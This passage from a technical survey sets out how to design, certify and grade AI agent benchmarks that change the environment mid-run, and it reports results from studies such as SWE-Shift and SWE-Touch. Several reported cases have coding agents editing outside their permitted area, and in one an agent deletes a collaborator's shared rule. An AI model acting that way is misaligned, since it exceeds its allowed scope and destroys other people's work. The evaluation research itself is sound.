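| The change never happened | The team still has room A, so the report is true | The calendar's record before and after the change |
| The change came too early | Another team had room A before the agent first looked | A log in which the agent receives the old value before the change |
| The task became impossible | No other suitable room is free | A scripted agent that completes the task after the change |
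| The agent couldn't have discovered the change | The calendar page keeps showing an old copy | A read after the change that returns the new value |
| The grader was wrong | It still expects room A | Runs with known results, some right and some wrong |

The converted Gaia2 tasks whose events never fired had the first of these faults. Similar problems are common even in tests where nothing is supposed to change. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* summarises an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had graders that didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded.

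### The four parts of a perturbation

Kadu and colleagues define a perturbation as

$$\rho=(\delta,\tau,c,g).$$

- $\delta$ is the state operator, the edit that the evaluator makes to the authoritative state.
- $\tau$ is the trigger, the event that sets off the edit.
- $c$ is the observation channel, which determines what the agent can see of the change, and where.
- $g$ is a guard that stops the edit from happening more than once.

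In the clinic task, for example, $\delta$ moves the session to a new location. The trigger $\tau$ arms once the portal has shown the agent the old location, then fires at the next request to the booking form. Only $c$ differed between the main conditions.

A trigger tied to a fixed point in the run is simpler but less reliable, because a quick agent may finish before the change and a slow one may not have seen the old value yet. In an earlier version of the clinic test, the change was set to fire at the agent's second request for the portal's home page. In three runs it never fired, and the researchers moved to the two-stage trigger. *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a robotics study, schedules each disturbance but triggers it immediately if the robot's gripper comes within 6 cm of an object before the scheduled time, so the disturbance always precedes contact.

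*PrimBench*, a benchmark for web agents, has useful rules for choosing the change. The same settings should always produce the same change. An attentive agent should be able to notice it, and a competent one should be able to work around it with a limited number of extra actions. The change should also resemble a failure that occurs in real services.

The benchmark intervenes in four places: the starting data, the server's records before the first page loads, the network, and the page in the browser. The first two interventions happen before the agent sees any records, so they can't make what it has seen out of date. The other two happen during the run, but they mostly affect how the service responds, for example by returning an error or ignoring a click. To test for stale information, an evaluator has to edit the records during the run, as in the clinic task.

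### Keeping the task the same

A change can also turn the task into a different one. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as the Same Task?* that if the evaluator disables the usual payment method but leaves an approved alternative, the task stays the same and only the plan has to change. If the evaluator instead replaces payee A with payee B in the trusted record, the agent has a new task, and the evaluator can learn little about the old one from its behaviour.

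Researchers have proposed writing a contract for each task and testing every altered version against it before any agent runs. An altered version must be well formed, contain only an edit that the evaluator allows, preserve the facts and outcome that define the task, and leave at least one approved plan that reaches that outcome. Measuring how similar two versions look can't replace this test, because similarity thresholds that admitted 95% of harmless edits also admitted 75% to 100% of edits that changed the task, such as swapping the payee.

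In a test with a mid-run change, the right answer is supposed to change, so the contract must keep constant the rule that produces the answer rather than the answer itself. For example, when the insurance limit rises, the right payment changes, but the user's instruction to apply the limit in force at approval stays the same.

Replaying a saved solution is a tempting way to check that a task is still possible. Shahriyar and colleagues compared this with a search of every approved route in 96 small test cases:

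| Alteration | Cases | Saved solution works | Valid test of the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a harmless note | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Usual route disabled or renamed | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Every route disabled | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra outcomes counted as success | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The saved solution was wrong about validity in half of the cases. It would be useless for the room test, where a script that always books room A should fail after the change. The evaluator needs a script that reads the calendar and responds to it.

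### A test for the room booking

The following design is an illustration. The calendar has three rooms. Rooms A and B each seat ten and are free on Thursday at 14:00, and room C holds another team's meeting. The agent can read and book rooms, draft invitations and send them. A draft needs a reservation number, so the agent has to book a room first. The user asks:

"Book room A for Thursday at 14:00, or room B if A isn't available, and invite the ten people on the list. Make sure we still have the room when the invitations go out."

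The goal condition is that the team holds room A if it is available and room B otherwise, and has no second reservation. Each of the ten people must also have exactly one current invitation, which names the right room, and the agent must not have caused any other booking to change.

| | Change before the final action | Change after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| State operator | Room A goes to another team | Room A goes to another team |
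| Trigger | The agent has received its confirmation for room A and makes its first request to draft an invitation | The agent submits its final report |
| Observation channel | No notice, but the calendar shows the new holder | No notice, but the calendar shows the new holder |
| Guard | Fires once, and room B stays free | Fires once, and room B stays free |
| Correct result | The team has room B and the invitations name it | The report is accurate as of the agent's last check |

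#### What the earlier change can fairly demand

The change happens when the agent drafts the invitations, because a change at the moment of sending would leave no time to discover it. The agent can then learn that the team has lost room A by reading the calendar once. The user asked the agent to make sure of the room, and room B is available, so an evaluator can fairly expect it to reread the calendar, book room B and correct the drafts before sending them.

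The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to score an agent that sends the invitations, rereads the calendar and then corrects them. That agent finishes with the right records, but the team didn't have the room when the invitations went out, so the agent should fail under this wording.

#### What the later change can fairly demand

Nobody can know which check will be the agent's last until the agent finishes, so its final report has to trigger the change. The test software holds the report back, reassigns the room, and then delivers the report to the user. No agent can detect this change before reporting, so an evaluator can't fairly expect the agent to have booked room B.

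The evaluator can still fail a report that claims more than the agent knew, such as "You will have room A on Thursday".

To test whether an agent can look after a booking, the evaluator has to ask it to. The request could include "keep watching the booking until the meeting starts, and move us to room B if we lose room A". After its first report, the agent would also need a way to resume running and permission to rebook. The evaluator could then require the agent to book a new room and correct the invitations within an hour of the change.

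### Certifying the test

Before testing any model, Kadu and colleagues certify each test case by checking that the change happens as intended, the agent can see what it is supposed to see, the task can still be completed, the case separates good behaviour from bad, and the grader works. Each of the five checks ends in a pass, a violation or an error. An error blocks the case, so a check that crashes can't count as a pass.

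Much of this relies on scripted agents whose results the evaluator knows in advance. For the earlier change in the room test, four scripts and two control conditions would expose many faults. One control has no change, and in the other the calendar assigns room C to a different team at the same trigger, which shouldn't affect the task.

| Scripted agent | No change | Room C reassigned | Room A reassigned |
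|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Books room A and never rereads | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always switches to room B after drafting | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rereads after drafting, and switches only if it has lost room A | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Any other pattern means the test isn't ready. If the second script passes in the last column, either the change didn't happen or the grader still checks for room A. If the fourth script fails there, the task may be impossible or the calendar may be showing old data. The user prefers room A because of the third script. If either room would do, an agent that always moved to room B would pass every time without noticing any change.

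The irrelevant change can also reveal faults in the test software. Suppose the software that edits the calendar accidentally locks it for a minute. Agents would then do worse when room A's booking changed, even if they handled the change well. They would also do worse when room C's booking changed, which would reveal the fault because that change doesn't affect the task.

Kadu and colleagues repeat the scripted runs on every generated case, because a sound template can still produce a case with no free appointment. In two earlier rounds of the clinic experiment, all 78 scripted runs gave the expected result. The scripts included one that used the old location and one that stopped after a single action.

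The researchers ran only 11 controls with the Claude models, nine with an irrelevant change and two with no change, and all passed. This suggests that the test machinery doesn't routinely break runs, but 11 controls are too few to measure how much a relevant change lowers the success rate. Measuring that requires many matched runs with and without the change.

Certification covers only the routes the scripts take, and a model may take a different one. The researchers' checks and audits found 11 defects in their own tests and graders. For seven of these defects, they had already scored a model's run using the faulty code.

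### Deciding which runs count

A certified test can still go wrong on a particular run, so the evaluator has to decide whether each run is valid, preferably before finding out whether the agent succeeded. Kadu and colleagues fix the rules in advance:

| What happened | Treatment in the clinic task |
|---|---|
| The model's provider rejected the request before any action | Replace the run |
| The application stopped responding | Replace the run |
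| The change fired at the wrong time, or the record didn't change | Replace the run |
| The agent didn't receive information the test had promised | Replace the run |
| The agent used up its actions without succeeding | Count as a failure |
| The agent finished the task wrongly | Count as a failure |

They allow at most two replacements per condition and six per experiment, which limits how far replacements can shape the result.

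Checking validity first matters because an evaluator who investigates only failures will discard faulty runs that failed but keep faulty runs that succeeded. The team's earlier code had this weakness because it accepted successes without checking that the runs were valid. When the researchers reviewed 53 successes from older experiments, they found nine that at least one version of their delivery rule would have excluded.

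A validity rule can also exclude runs that failed because of the agent's own mistakes. In an earlier clinic experiment, Sonnet 5 succeeded in 6 of 10 runs when the page displayed the new location. In three of the four failures, it had received the location as text but hadn't opened the screenshot. The original rule treated the information as undelivered in those runs. Excluding them would have raised the result to 6 of 7, even though opening the screenshot was up to the agent.

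Runs in which the change never happens are harder to classify. In the room test, an agent might give up before drafting any invitations. Replacing that run would give a weak agent another attempt, while counting it as a failure would blame the agent for a change it never faced. Kadu and colleagues count such runs as failures in the insurance task and replace them in the clinic task. If the agent stopped early, counting the run as a failure seems fairer, as long as the evaluator reports these runs separately.

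*Imagining Recovery* excludes episodes in which a scheduled change of goal never occurs. It also excludes episodes in which the new goal is already met when the change occurs, since a robot could then succeed by doing nothing. The study skips the same invalid starting positions for every method, so that no method gets an easier set.

### Grading against a moving state

The grader should work out the expected answer from the authoritative state at the relevant moment. For the earlier change in the room test, the right room is

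$$\text{room}(t)=\begin{cases}A & \text{if room A is available to the team at time } t,\\ B & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the moment the agent sends the invitations.

The test software therefore has to save enough of the state at that moment. In the older clinic experiments, the agent was supposed to take the nearest later appointment that was free, but the records didn't show which appointments were free when it booked. When Kadu and colleagues later checked the results with a separate program, it could confirm the location in all 46 successes but couldn't fully confirm any of the successes.

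#### Looking for damage

An agent can reach the right result and still harm something else, for example by cancelling another team's meeting to free a room. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, look for such damage by comparing the whole database before and after a run. Their benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. For each run, the grader computes

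$$\Delta S=\text{Diff}(S_{\text{start}},S_{\text{end}}),$$

which lists every entry that the run added, deleted or modified.

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document and add a tag to the correct copy. The grader requires one matching deletion and one matching update. It also allows changes to fields on an approved list, such as the time of the last edit. Any other change gives the agent a score of zero, no matter how many requirements it met.

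*PrimBench* is more lenient. Its grader subtracts 0.15 from a maximum score of 1 for an unexplained change to a type of record the task involves, and 0.20 for a change to any other type. Partial scores help developers see what an agent can do, but a user whose colleague has lost a meeting would probably prefer the stricter rule.

A test that compares states can still pass an agent that does nothing, because such an agent doesn't damage anything. ddkang reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, whose grader compares database states and looks for expected text.

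#### Separating the evaluator's change from the agent's

Pysklo and colleagues run each agent in its own isolated copy of the environment, so every difference comes from the agent. That is no longer true when the test itself changes the environment mid-run. Their scoring rule would count the reassignment of room A as damage by the agent, and every run would score zero.

Ignoring room A's record would be risky because the grader would miss the agent overriding another team's booking. Suppose the agent discovers the change and takes room A back from the other team, which it can do because it has permission to edit bookings. Room A was free at the start and belongs to the user's team at the end, so the comparison looks the same as in a perfect run where nothing changed.

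Saving the state immediately before and after the perturbation solves this. If $S_{-}$ and $S_{+}$ are those two states, the agent's own changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{agent}}=\text{Diff}(S_{\text{start}},S_{-})\cup\text{Diff}(S_{+},S_{\text{end}}).$$

The union leaves out the perturbation but includes the agent's removal of the other team's booking, which appears in the second part. This assumes the agent changes nothing during the perturbation, so the test software has to hold the agent's requests until the perturbation is over.

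#### What a final snapshot can miss

A condition can be true for a while but false by the time the grader checks it. In the version with the later change, the team has room A when the agent last checks but loses it before the user reads the report, so a snapshot taken afterwards would make an accurate report look false. A late snapshot would also make it look as though the sales file, which arrived in time and vanished at 40 seconds, had never arrived.

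Temporary failures can also be missing from the final records. If the agent sends ten invitations to room A and corrects them five minutes later, the final records may be the same as if it had waited and sent them correctly. The grader therefore needs the state when the invitations went out, the state when the agent reported, a log of every change in between, and the report itself. Kadu and colleagues require the agent's final report to match the record it committed, so a correct booking with a false description fails.

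### Testing the grader with corrupted records

To test their grading, Kadu and colleagues had parts of the evidence altered in saved records of real runs. In one kind of altered record, the change in conditions appears to happen before the agent saw the old value. A good grader should either exclude that run or mark the affected requirement as failed.

For the first set, GPT-6 received excerpts from the rules and a description of the files, but no code or results. It specified 56 cases and their correct verdicts. The researchers implemented those for which they had a suitable run, and a second GPT-6 chat confirmed that 36 matched their descriptions. For the second set, a Gemini agent designed the cases and also wrote the program that created them, which the researchers ran without reading it. They compared their full grading system with short programs that check the raw logs:

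| Set | Grader | Caught | Accepted as clean | No verdict or outside its scope | Valid records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 26 corrupted | Full system | 24 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| First, 26 corrupted | Simple log checks | 4 | 19 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Second, 39 corrupted | Full system | 25 | 12 | 2 | 3 of 16 |
| Second, 39 corrupted | Simple log checks | 4 | 30 | 5 | 0 of 16 |

The full system accepted none of the 26 corrupted records in the first set. It rejected 24 and stopped without a verdict on the other two because a file was missing. The second set is the harder test because the researchers neither built nor reviewed its cases, and the system accepted almost a third of the corrupted records in that set.

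Some of those cases were faulty. After seeing the scores, the researchers disputed 19 of the Gemini agent's 56 expected verdicts. Three of the disputed cases, for instance, were identical to the original record. On the undisputed cases, the system caught 25 of 29 corrupted records and accepted two. These results are probably closer to its real performance on these cases, but the researchers had a reason to look for faults in cases their system had failed, so they were right to keep the original figures as well.

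The comparison also understates how well simple log checks can work, because many corruptions affected information that the short programs didn't read. In a further comparison limited to faults the short programs were meant to find, the full system and the short program each caught 11 of 12 in the clinic task. In the insurance task, the full system caught 10 of 12 and the short program caught 6.

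The short program caught one fault that the full system missed. Somebody had added a second approval request to the access log, and the full system accepted it because it required at least one request rather than exactly one. The full system also accepted a record with its last steps missing, because it checked the listed steps but not whether the list was complete. An evaluator building the room test could try the same faults by adding a second reservation or deleting the end of the log.

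### Live services and frozen copies

An evaluator can run a test on a live service, on a frozen copy, or on a private copy that changes only when the evaluator changes it. A live service has the delays, limits and odd behaviour that agents will meet in use. But it may change between runs, and the evaluator may not know whether a failure came from the planned change or something else.

The expected answer can also become outdated. According to ddkang, part of OSWorld's grading relied on the layout of real websites. After one site removed a label from its page, the grader could no longer find the date the agent had entered and marked correct actions as wrong. Changes to websites made agents' scores 28 percentage points too low.

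Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, ran two research benchmarks with live web access and again with saved copies of the pages, keeping the software around the model the same. Every model they compared scored higher with the saved copies:

| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Saved copies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 34.5 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 7.5 |
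| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 37.7 |

In the live runs, some pages had disappeared, some sites blocked automated visitors, and some results contained so much advertising that they filled the space available to the model. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have blamed the models for the resulting failures.

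The researchers built the saved copies from the benchmarks' own reference sources and checked them by hand, so the models had cleaner text and fewer irrelevant pages to search. The differences therefore don't measure how much harm a changing web does. Zhu and colleagues make the same point. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones may cope better with messy pages.

A private copy of a service has some of the advantages of both. Pysklo and colleagues reproduce the public interfaces of the four services and start every run from the same data. They aim for the copies to behave like the originals only for the kinds of request that the tasks use, which is reasonable for a fixed world. They also treat notifications and caching as irrelevant, but these can decide the result of a test with mid-run changes. An agent can learn of a change from a notification, or miss it because a cache returns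 old data. A copy of the calendar for the room test would have to reproduce both notifications and caching.

A private copy is usually better for comparing agents, because every agent can face the same change at the same point in its work. Live trials are more useful for finding out which changes to include. For example, an evaluator could build a copy with the same spread of delays that Orzechowski and colleagues recorded in their live file transfers. If the test needs a live service, the evaluator can run a scripted agent immediately before and after each model. If the script fails, the service may have changed, and the evaluator shouldn't count the model's failure until they know why the script failed.

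## Measuring how much success a change costs

Even in a sound test, a low score after a change doesn't prove that the change caused the failures. Huang and colleagues published detailed records of 24 cases from SWE-Shift, their benchmark for coding agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. After a change, the agent succeeded in 4 cases and failed in 20. But when it continued from the same points without any change, it failed in 13 of those 20 cases anyway:

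| | Succeeded after the change | Failed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the change | 4 | 7 |
| Failed without the change | 0 | 13 |

The change could have caused only seven of the agent's failures, but an evaluator who ran only the changed tasks would have attributed 20 to it.

Running each task twice from the beginning, once with the change and once without, is better but still unreliable, because two runs of the same agent can diverge before the change arrives. By then, one may be nearly finished and the other may already have gone wrong. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, in 60,000 runs on repairs to real software, runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

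### Two continuations from one saved point

Matched continuations share everything up to the change. SWE-Shift creates them in four steps:

1. The agent works on the task normally for a set number of actions.
2. The test software saves the agent's history, the files, the available tools, the settings and the counters.
3. It restores this saved point twice. Nothing changes in the "Clean" continuation. In the "Shifted" continuation, the software makes the change immediately.
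4. The agent finishes both continuations, with up to a million tokens for each, and the evaluator judges each one under the conditions that apply in it.

In one scenario, the agent has to add a power function to the Apache Druid database. In the Shifted continuation, a maintainer replaces the list of arithmetic operations with a registry protected by locks. The agent now has to register the new function there and leave the locks in place. GPT-5.6 Sol read the new registry, added the function correctly and passed.

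The accuracy of the comparison depends on the saved point. *RippleCP* (2026), which uses a similar method to measure when it is worth saving a coding agent's work, stores files and the agent's transcript but not running processes or tool sessions. A server that the agent started may therefore be gone when the agent resumes. This affects both continuations equally, but the evaluator didn't intend the change. Huang and colleagues restored each scenario repeatedly to check that the results were consistent.

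### Twelve kinds of change at nine moments

SWE-Shift has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change. Huang and colleagues built them from 23 starting points in 17 software projects, which means many scenarios share the same underlying task.

| Kind of change | What happens | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| User's code | The user adds valid code where the agent is working | Keep the user's code working |
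| User's interface | A public interface or data format changes | Meet the new rules and stay compatible |
| Collaborator, direct | A colleague edits the target code or something it uses directly | Build on the edit |
| Collaborator, indirect | A more distant dependency changes | Take it into account |
| Runtime and resources | A process, lock, port or cache changes | Recover without disturbing other resources |
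| Tool and session | A tool's rules or the agent's session change, so earlier calls are no longer valid | Find and use the current interface |
| External effects | An operation's real result differs from its response | Check the record and reverse only what it may reverse |
| Disclosure | An existing requirement becomes visible | Meet it |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence corrects an earlier belief | Apply the correction and keep to it |
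| Goal revision | Someone with authority changes the goal | Follow the new goal |
| Stale evidence | A source starts returning a result from an earlier state | Get current evidence |
| Misbound evidence | Evidence belongs to another request, branch or session | Check where it came from |

Only some of these involve a change in the world the agent is working on. A newly disclosed requirement was there all along, so the agent has to revise mistaken or incomplete beliefs rather than update them to track a change. In the published stale-evidence cases, the code and the task also stay the same, and only the source of evidence changes.

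To choose when each change happens, Huang and colleagues take a reference solution and count the actions $N$ that come before the first one affected by the change. The nine changes come after

$$k_j=\left\lceil\frac{jN}{10}\right\rceil,\qquad j=1,\dots,9$$

actions. If $N=20$, for example, they come after 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 actions. The evaluated agent chooses its own route, so after 18 actions it may have written a repair or still be reading the code. Nine moments for each of 120 scenarios give 1,080 pairs of continuations per system.

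### What counts as a success

A continuation succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. If $v_j$ is 1 when the agent passes check $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the result is the product

$$Y=\prod_j v_j,$$

so a single failed check makes the whole result zero.

| Check | What the evaluator requires | Clean | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The code does what the user asked | Yes | Yes |
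| Preservation | Valid existing work still functions | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited effects | The agent caused nothing it was told to avoid | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | The agent followed the current goal | Yes | Yes |
| Access and budget | The agent stayed within its information and token limits | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh observation | The agent looked at the state after the change and before its first edit | No | Yes |
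| Recovery | The agent took the required recovery steps in order, then looked at the state again after its last edit | No | Yes |

The Shifted continuation has more checks than the Clean one, so a difference between their success rates can come from the extra duties as well as from the disruption. Suppose an agent repairs equally well in both continuations and passes 67% of the Clean ones. If it passes each of two extra Shifted checks 80% of the time, independently, its Shifted success rate will be $0.67\times0.8^2\approx 43\%$.

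Huang and colleagues combine the results in two ways. For pair $i$, let $C_i$ and $S_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeds in the Clean and Shifted continuations, and let $P_i$ be 1 if it had verifiably finished before the change was due. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the paired success rate (PSR) and the conditional retention rate (CRR) are

$$\text{PSR}=\sum_i w_i\max(C_iS_i,\,P_i),\qquad \text{CRR}=\frac{\sum_i w_iC_iS_i}{\sum_i w_iC_i}.$$

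PSR is the share of all pairs in which the agent either succeeded both in the Clean run and after the change, or finished early. CRR is the share of Clean successes that the agent repeated after the change, with no credit for finishing early.

Suppose there are ten pairs with equal weight. The agent succeeds in six Clean continuations and also succeeds in the Shifted continuation for two of those six. In one further pair, it had finished before the change was due, and it fails in the remaining three. Then

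$$\text{PSR}=\frac{2+1}{10}=30\%,\qquad \text{CRR}=\frac{2}{6}\approx 33\%.$$

### Results for 17 systems

Every system that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded less often after a change. The table gives percentages for eight of the 17, with the drop in percentage points:

| System | Clean | Shifted | Drop | PSR | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | 42.56 | 20.34 | 30.20 |
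| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | 43.68 | 16.88 | 26.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | 37.67 | 14.78 | 26.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22 | 12.56 | 33.66 | 11.30 | 23.94 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41 | 12.09 | 19.32 | 8.20 | 25.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37 | 10.29 | 19.08 | 8.83 | 29.15 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50 | 7.97 | 12.53 | 7.10 | 34.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23 | 1.16 | 10.07 | 0.90 | 6.02 |

Stronger coding agents completed more tasks after a change, but they didn't keep a clearly larger share of their Clean successes. That share was between 21% and 35% for 15 of the 17 systems. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest share, although GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than three times as often in both kinds of continuation. This doesn't make Kimi-K2.6 more robust, because a weaker agent's Clean successes are probably concentrated in easier tasks, which may also be easier to finish after a change.

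Results varied much more between kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Systems with zero PSR | Examples of higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and session | 17 of 17 | None |
| Stale evidence | 17 of 17 | None |
| Runtime and resources | 16 of 17 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 0.6% |
| Disclosure | 13 of 17 | Claude Fable 5.1, 16.2%; GPT-6 Astra, 14.9% |
| External effects | 13 of 17 | GPT-6 Astra, 22.1%; GLM-5.3-Flash, 18.5% |
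| Collaborator, indirect | Not given | GPT-6 Astra, 57.3%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 39.3% |
| User's code | Not given | Kimi-K3, 63.5%; Claude Fable 5.1, 60.8% |

Agents did best when someone had edited the code, which a coding agent reads anyway. The overall scores give each kind of change equal weight, so they don't predict how an agent would do in a workplace where colleagues edit files every day and sessions rarely change.

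#### Early and late changes

Some systems did worse when the change came late in the run than when it came early, but others did not. Huang and colleagues compared the average PSR for changes at the last three moments with the average for changes at the first three. The late average was 20.05 points lower for GPT-6 Astra, 15.43 lower for Claude Fable 5.1, 12.53 lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.93 lower for Claude Opus 5. It was 2.97 points higher for GLM-5.3-Flash and 2.20 higher for Kimi-K2.6.

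The losses might occur because an agent that has already written a repair has more to reconsider, but it also has a longer history and less work left. PSR also depends on the Clean result, so a lower score at a late moment could partly come from fewer Clean successes. The timing results therefore don't establish that late changes are harder to handle.

### Work that the original tests don't protect

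After a change, an agent can pass the tests for the original task and still destroy someone else's work. In one detailed case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make Django, a web framework, cancel out matching database operations that add and remove an index. While it worked, a collaborator added a shared rule for when such operations may be combined. The agent used the rule at first, then deleted it and wrote its own comparison. All 39 original tests passed, because they couldn't have covered the collaborator's rule. The preservation check failed because the rule was missing, and the agent had also edited code outside the permitted area.

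An agent can also keep a change but defeat its purpose. In a case based on Fluentd, a log collection program, the change had replaced an old worker process with a new one and added code to tell their messages apart. The agent fixed the original fault and passed the original tests, but its code accepted a confirmation that belonged to the old worker.

GPT-5.6 Sol handled a similar change well in gRPC, a system that lets programs call one another over a network. The task was to keep the last usable addresses when a lookup briefly failed. A collaborator had added a function to control how the program reported these failures. The agent read the change, sent its own error reports through that function and passed every check.

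#### When the agent should override the edit

Sometimes the agent should not preserve the other person's work. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests edits that conflict with the user's own request. When the agent reads or edits the relevant code, a simulated user inserts a small, plausible change and sends a message about it. The edit doesn't solve the task, and even the reference repair fails if the edit stays in place, so the agent has to recognise the conflict and correct the code.

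Nine models attempted 200 tasks three times with these edits and three times without. The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points with the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 85.2% to 83.3%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B went from 57.2% to 40.7%. In a control with seven of the models, the simulated user made a helpful edit that didn't solve the task. The average changed by only 0.1 points, so the conflict caused the earlier drop, not the interruption.

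Tan and colleagues found that in 63.3% of failed runs on tasks the model had solved without the edit, the conflicting code was still active at the end. Telling the model about the edit didn't reliably help. Four models were tested on the same edits with and without a message announcing them. Only GLM 5.1 clearly did better with the message, while MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max did slightly worse.

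The loss in *SWE-Touch* is much smaller than in SWE-Shift, but the two numbers measure different things. Tan and colleagues apply the original tests in both conditions, so the agent has no extra duties after the edit. They compare separate runs instead of continuations from a saved point, with three runs per condition to reduce the effect of chance. The original tests suit edits that the agent should override, but would have passed the Django repair that deleted a collaborator's rule.

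An agent that always reverts other people's edits would do well in *SWE-Touch* and badly on the collaborator changes in SWE-Shift, and an agent that always keeps them would do the reverse. In ordinary work, an agent needs to revert some edits and keep others. Tan and colleagues also analysed published logs of developers working with coding agents and found that the user had changed the code in 59% of sessions.

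### What helped after a change

Huang and colleagues gave five systems more and more help after the change. They first added a notice that something had changed, then added a read-only refresh of the current state, and finally removed all dialogue from before the change. Together, the three measures raised PSR by 5.98 to 8.71 points, but PSR still reached only 10.89% to 17.54%.

Removing the old dialogue added the most points for four of the five systems, including 5.50 for MiniMax-M2.7. For Qwen3.8-27B, refreshing the state added slightly more (2.89 points, against 2.63). The old dialogue contains outdated readings and plans based on them, so these gains are consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that a model can act on an old fact even when the new one is in its context. But the agents already had the notice and the refreshed state when the dialogue was removed, so the experiment doesn't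 measure the effect of a reset alone.

Deleting history may also make the agent repeat work it no longer remembers. To isolate the effect of this choice, *When to Forget* (2026) resumes an agent from one saved point and varies the treatment of a block of failed attempts, leaving the rest of the history unchanged. It counts the tokens used in the whole continuation, since repeated searches can cancel out the tokens saved by a shorter history.

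Huang and colleagues varied the token budget from half a million to 16 million per continuation. Each doubling up to 4 million raised PSR by between 0.79 and 2.67 points, but going from 4 million to 16 million raised it by at most 0.28 points in total, to between 7.15% and 11.98%. So most of the remaining failures must have causes other than a shortage of tokens.

### Whether the zeros mean inability

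For several reasons, the universal zeros don't prove that current agents are unable to handle stale evidence or a changed session.

PSR is zero if the agent fails either continuation. The detailed records contain two tool-and-session cases and two stale-evidence cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed both the Clean and Shifted continuations in all four. The change can't explain the zero PSR in those cases, because the agent also failed without it. Four cases from one system can't explain the zeros for all 17 systems, but they make it important to look at the Clean and Shifted rates separately for each kind of change.

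An agent may also do the requested work and still score zero, because the checks cover more than working code. In one stale-evidence case, the agent had to add a software package to a list of version numbers in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The source of test evidence had started returning an old result. The agent restored the current source, added the package and ran the available tests, and its work passed the evaluator's task check. The agent still failed because it hadn't fetched the evidence again from the restored source and had edited outside the permitted area. In another scikit-learn case, the agent went outside its permitted area partly by adding a test, which many developers would welcome.

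The zeros also don't imply that the systems are generally unable to recheck. Claude Opus 5, one of the 17 systems, always rechecked the policy in the insurance experiment by Kadu and colleagues, although the instructions there gave it a clear reason to.

#### What the admission checks rule out

Before testing any model, Huang and colleagues checked that each scenario behaved as intended:

| Scripted case | Required result |
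|---|---|
| Reference repair, no change | Passes every Clean check |
| Same repair, ignoring the change | Fails a task or preservation check |
| Repair planned from the old state | Fails at least one Shifted check |
| Valid recovery after the change | Passes |
| A different valid recovery | Passes |
| Deliberately faulty repairs | Fail |

Scripts using only the tools available to the agents passed all 120 scenarios and all 1,080 combinations of scenario and moment. The zeros therefore don't come from impossible tasks or from a grader that accepts only one sequence of actions.

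The checks don't show whether an agent without inside knowledge could reasonably have known what the evaluator wanted, because whoever writes a recovery script already knows that the evidence source needs refreshing and which files the agent may edit. A trial with human developers who had only the agent's instructions and tools would be better evidence. If they also scored zero, the instructions or checks would need revising.

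### How much chance can explain

A model may behave differently each time it is restored to the same saved point. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this randomness remains uncontrolled, and they report their main results without margins of error. In *RippleCP*, the randomness could reverse the result for a single pair when it was repeated, so the study repeats unstable pairs and keeps the contradictory results.

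In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even when the model was set to choose its most likely output. SWE-Shift used this setting for the 13 systems that Huang and colleagues ran on their own machines.

Chance affects the measures differently. The following calculation is an illustration and not part of the study. Let $p$ be an agent's probability of success from a particular saved point, and suppose the change makes no difference. If the two continuations are independent, the agent succeeds in both with probability $p^2$. Averaged over all saved points, the expected retention is

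$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}\ \ge\ E[p].$$

A harmless change can therefore lead to a retention rate well below 100%, possibly as low as the average Clean rate. GPT-6 Astra's average Clean rate is 67%, so chance can't account for its retention rate of 30%. Kimi-K2.6's average Clean rate is 20.5%, which is below its retention rate of 34.6%, so its retention rate alone is no evidence that the changes did any harm.

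The drop from Clean to Shifted is more useful here because a harmless change would leave the two averages equal, apart from noise. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 20.50% to 7.97%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only the Clean continuation for 47% of pairs by weight, and in only the Shifted continuation for about 4%. Drops this large across all 17 systems are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the extra checks may account for part of them. The 0.63-point difference in PSR between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

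### Agents that finish before the change

Huang and colleagues replay and check the agent's work before giving credit in PSR for finishing early, but they don't apply the change to the finished code. This seems fair because the agent did what the user asked while the original conditions held.

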